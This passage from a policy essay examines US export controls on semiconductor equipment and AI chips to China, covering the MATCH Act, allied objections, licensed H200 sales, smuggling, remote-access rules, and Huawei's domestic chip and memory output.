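The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), an advocacy paper for tighter controls, says that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, from the Netherlands. New sales bans can't bring these machines back, but the machines need regular maintenance, which still gives the suppliers some power over them. Washington has asked ASML to stop maintaining and updating machines in Chinese factories. Stopping would break ASML's contracts with its customers, and it is more to ask of an ally than refusing new orders.

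The partial alignment probably still delayed China more than American controls alone would have. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, which has had to make its most advanced chips with older equipment. The alignment failed mostly in its timing and coverage. Observers disagree about whether a permanent organisation would correct this or drive away the members it needed.

### A new regime, or American pressure

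Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, proposed a successor to CoCom in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Allied governments had just changed their laws to impose controls on Russia that went well beyond the existing regimes' control lists. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to make this cooperation permanent before it faded. They thought unilateral controls eventually become ineffective and counterproductive.

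They propose that a core group of "techno-democracies" first write down what they had already agreed about Russia. Each government would then get the legal power to control exports to particular countries and users, and would assign more staff to enforcement. In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and their exports would be exempt from most American extraterritorial controls, which would give allies a practical reason to join.

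Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal regime because they think it would force allies to choose a side. Some allies hesitated to join CoCom even in 1949, when the threat, then from the Soviet Union, was greater than today and much less trade was at stake. South Korea might refuse to join a new regime, and Washington would then have to threaten it with sanctions. Wolf and Weinstein also want the regime to address human rights abuses and to secure supply chains, but each added purpose would make it harder for members to agree.

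This last objection is sound, but it applies more to a broad regime than to a narrow one. Lind and Mastanduno also argue that Chinese firms could stockpile machines partly because the suppliers had no institution. If separate negotiations cause damaging delays, the suppliers need some way to act together, even if they don't call it a new CoCom. If the three main equipment suppliers quietly agreed to announce changes on the same day, they would solve much of the timing problem without asking South Korea to publicly take a side.

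Washington can also try to close the gaps with extraterritorial controls, which it has widened in steps. In October 2023 it claimed authority over advanced foreign lithography equipment with any American content, however little. In December 2024, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, it extended its controls to certain equipment made in foreign plants if the plant, or a major component of the plant, contains even one American chip.

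Extraterritorial controls could lead foreign companies to design American technology out of their products, as they did with satellites. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that American suppliers could lose sales around the world as well as in China. Replacing American technology in lithography machines would probably take many years because the machines are so complicated. In the short term, ASML and Tokyo Electron would find it very hard to do without American parts. Extraterritorial controls are therefore likely to be more effective now than they were in the pipeline dispute, but using them too often would weaken them.

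### The MATCH Act

Congress is now close to making this threat law. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (2026) explains that the original bill would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese companies by name: Huawei, the chip manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Lawmakers say this would stop these companies from buying equipment for an older factory and later moving it to a more advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

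The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give the administration 150 days to persuade allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls. The administration would then have to certify to Congress that all of them had done so. If it could not, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to the allies' companies under the foreign direct product rule. The House bill allows one delay of up to 90 days if the allies are clearly moving towards alignment, according to a summary by ModernAction. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that companies that defied the rule could face fines, the seizure of assets, or the loss of American technology.

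The sponsors argue that the present arrangement is unfair as well as leaky. American toolmakers have to turn down Chinese business that Dutch and Japanese companies can accept. Congressman Jefferson Shreve said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, that being out of step with allies creates openings for China. Senator Andy Kim, quoted by Manufacturing Dive, presented the bill as a way to strengthen diplomacy. The Cold War record partly supports them. When the United States restricted more exports than its partners did, its firms lost sales to European and Japanese rivals and the Soviets got the technology anyway.

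The bill has moved quickly. By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version, and senators were planning to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the package. The negotiators kept the 150-day deadline but softened the rules on servicing. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would now need American permission instead. The negotiators had not released the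 final text of the defence bill by 4 December.

The Dutch government has objected strongly. In November it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It objects over sovereignty as well as money, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and has also taken its case to Brussels. On 27 November, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

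The softer servicing rule may reduce the cost to ASML, but it doesn't resolve the Dutch complaint about sovereignty, because a Dutch company would still need US permission to repair a Dutch machine in China. The rule's effect would depend largely on how many permits the United States granted.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, though it could still be right. Its chief executive also said that Chinese demand for equipment remained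 strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond. If so, Chinese chipmakers still need a good deal of foreign equipment that the suppliers could withhold.

Japan would face a similar choice, because the bill also covers Tokyo Electron. A ban on sales to the whole of China would be hard to reconcile with Japan's practice of not naming China in its controls. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

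The law would make the American threat more believable, because officials could no longer postpone a confrontation indefinitely. That could persuade the Dutch and the Japanese to pass their own controls, which would at least let them run the licensing themselves. But the law would also make it harder for the United States to back down if they refused, as European governments did in 1982. If the president signs the bill by the end of December with the deadline unchanged, the allies will have until about the end of May 2027 to decide. They will have until late August if the final text keeps the 90-day extension and the administration uses it.

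## Are the controls on China holding?

Chinese companies get computing power for AI in four ways. They buy American chips that Washington has licensed for sale, buy smuggled ones, rent time on chips in other countries, and buy chips made in China. Smuggling evades the controls. Renting was legal until November 2026, so it was a gap in the rules, and licensed sales are ones the American government chose to allow. Chinese-made chips count against the controls only to the extent that they replace chips China can't buy. The controls have not prevented China from building advanced AI, so "holding" here has to mean that they still delay China, or keep computing power scarce and expensive there.

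Analysts compare computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the unit as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The unit doesn't account for software or memory, and it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, because their software is much less mature.

### Chips that Washington chose to sell

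Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with the American rules, but Washington briefly banned it in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified lifting the ban by saying that China would not otherwise restart shipments of critical materials.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. It exceeds the performance threshold in the controls almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 Washington began reviewing applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through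 the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Far fewer than that seem to have arrived, in large part because Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, while several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why or said whether the halt is permanent.

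An H200 contains the same processor as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-thirds of what the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce in 2026.

The H20 and H200 decisions are weak evidence about whether denial works. They are better evidence about American resolve and how much China can get in return for its minerals. CoCom's members also approved exceptions, which were different from smuggling. A sale would be evidence against the controls if Washington had allowed it because China already had an equally good chip, but Huawei's best chip has about half the H100's computing speed.

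### Smuggled chips

Researchers can't observe chip smuggling directly, so they infer its size from reported cases, and their estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China's total computing power, against which the smuggled chips should be compared, is also uncertain. ChinaTalk can only hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate of it.

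Prosecutors have brought some large cases. One that became public in 2026, which Fortune values at $2.5 billion, involves the American server maker Super Micro. In another, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology reseller over an alleged $300 million scheme, according to a headline that appeared alongside Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*.

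Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips, costs about $40,000 and has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. If all $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case had gone to B300s, it would have bought roughly 62,000 of them, equivalent to about 156,000 H100s. The true number is probably lower, because servers contain much besides AI chips. Even the higher number is less than a fifth of Huawei's expected output for 2026 and less than 1 percent of Nvidia's. The chips from one such case could equip a very good Chinese laboratory, but they would not close the gap with the United States.

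### Chips rented abroad

Renting foreign computing power is probably the larger channel. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, before Washington changed the law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the company knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a firm headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese. Data centres that already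 serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. This licence requirement targets smuggling more than renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further change that leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer falls below the control threshold.

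Enforcement has been uneven. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted foreign firms. The Singapore company was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had earlier paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and had delayed the listing for months. BIS issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

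Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027. The ratio would be twelve if Washington enforced the rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming that the American total is about the same in both cases, renting, smuggling and licensed H200 sales would supply roughly half of the computing power available to Chinese firms. That is a lot of leakage for a policy of denial, though the figure is a projection and Washington permitted much of the supply.

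Renting has an advantage for Washington over selling because the chips stay outside China and the provider can cut the customer off. But the rule covers Chinese companies, not Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps those models spread. A Chinese developer can therefore reach users abroad without owning or renting all the chips that serve them.

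### Chips made at home

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's processors with DUV lithography. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Reaching even SMIC's density requires repeated exposures, which slow production and raise costs. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, or that a Chinese EUV machine will be ready before 2030.

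Huawei's chip designs give some idea of SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of the pieces used in these chips. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to get more working chips from each wafer.

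Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's output at only 1 to 2 percent of American production. In the same unit, the institute's figure for Huawei is less than half of Epoch AI's, but both estimates put Huawei far behind.

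Memory limits Huawei's output even more than processors do at present. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 divides up as follows:

| Huawei chip | Number | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, available from Chinese makers |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
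| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of this year's chips depend on foreign memory, and half use slower memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, is expanding very quickly. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be up to twenty times its output this year, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

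China's biggest data centres reflect the shortage. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips probably filled them. Their central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, so even this site probably contains a lot of foreign-made silicon.

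Chinese AI companies are nevertheless starting to use Huawei's chips for serious work. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This frees Nvidia chips for training, but it doesn't show that Huawei has solved the earlier training problem, because answering users' requests with a finished model is easier than training a new one.

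### Do the controls build a rival?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued for years that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and lose a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Lewis makes much the same argument about finished chips.

The industry also complains of lost revenue. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and about 2 percent of it came from licensed sales to China. Unrestricted sales to China would surely bring in more, but the controls have hardly left the company short of money.

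Whether the controls are helping China build a rival chip industry is a harder question. The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own industry long before 2022, and SemiAnalysis points out that China had already pushed out Google in the 2010s partly to foster domestic firms. The best evidence for this view is Beijing's treatment of the H200. Washington offered China a better chip than any it could make, Chinese companies wanted it, and Beijing held most of the supply at the border. If Beijing will ration American chips even during a shortage, selling more of them is unlikely to keep China dependent. Huang's defenders could answer that Beijing behaves this way because four years of controls made it distrust American supply. That may be partly true, but relaxing the controls now would not restore its trust.

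The controls help Huawei improve its software, because the scarcity of foreign chips pushes Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's, and these demanding customers find the faults. But Huawei is short of memory and SMIC is short of good chipmaking machines, so extra demand does little to raise output this year or next, although the revenue may pay for more factories later.

Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 give some idea of how strong the rival-building effect would have to be. They show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms:

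| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Make deals, and let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce controls on chips, renting and smuggling | 17 | 5 |

If Huang was completely right, deals would guarantee slow growth in China, strict controls would guarantee fast growth, and the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. If he was only partly right, the United States would do better by enforcing the controls, at least until 2030. After that his case gets stronger, because a large Chinese chip industry would still be growing.

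### Machines against chips

The controls on machines have held better than the controls on chips. Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented advanced Nvidia chips, but SMIC still has no EUV machine, so its transistors are half as dense as TSMC's. This supports Lewis's view that governments can block machines more easily than chips. The main exception is the stockpiled DUV machines, without which SMIC could not make Huawei's processors.

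High-bandwidth memory only partly fits his division. It is now the tightest limit on Huawei's production, even though it is a finished component, the kind of product he thinks is hard to control, and China did stockpile and smuggle it. A control on components can evidently constrain a buyer once its stockpile runs down, if few companies make the component and the buyer needs very large quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei spent over $40 billion smuggling ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

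Rhodium Group's numbers also count against Lewis's advice to sell China the chips. Strict chip controls more than triple the American lead if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, as the machine controls are meant to ensure, but increase it by only about two-thirds if chipmaking grows quickly. Chip controls therefore help most when the machine controls are working, and selling China chips gives up much of what the machine controls achieve.

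### Leaking like the Soviets, learning faster

Like the Soviet Union, China has obtained much from abroad despite the controls. But while Soviet engineers mostly copied, Huawei designs around its shortages. It built one version of its Ascend 950 chip for the stage of answering a request where memory speed matters least, and it makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei's links 384, and Huawei plans to ship one with 8,192 this year. Such systems use more power and are harder to program, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the largest one works.

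Beijing is also trying to avoid the Soviet scramble for scarce equipment. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, one senior official, Ding Xuexiang, oversees both national science policy and the group that steers money to the chip industry, and a national network launched in 2022 pools computing power across the country. But Alibaba, Baidu and other chip designers still compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese memory.

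The controls are one reason that Chinese laboratories have less computing power. Chan testified to Congress that another is their much smaller access to capital. Some of the gap would therefore remain if the controls ended.

So far this learning has let China keep pace without catching up. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, within the range Mountain gave for the Soviet lag in electronics. But the gap in speed is growing. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's today, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about seventeen next year.
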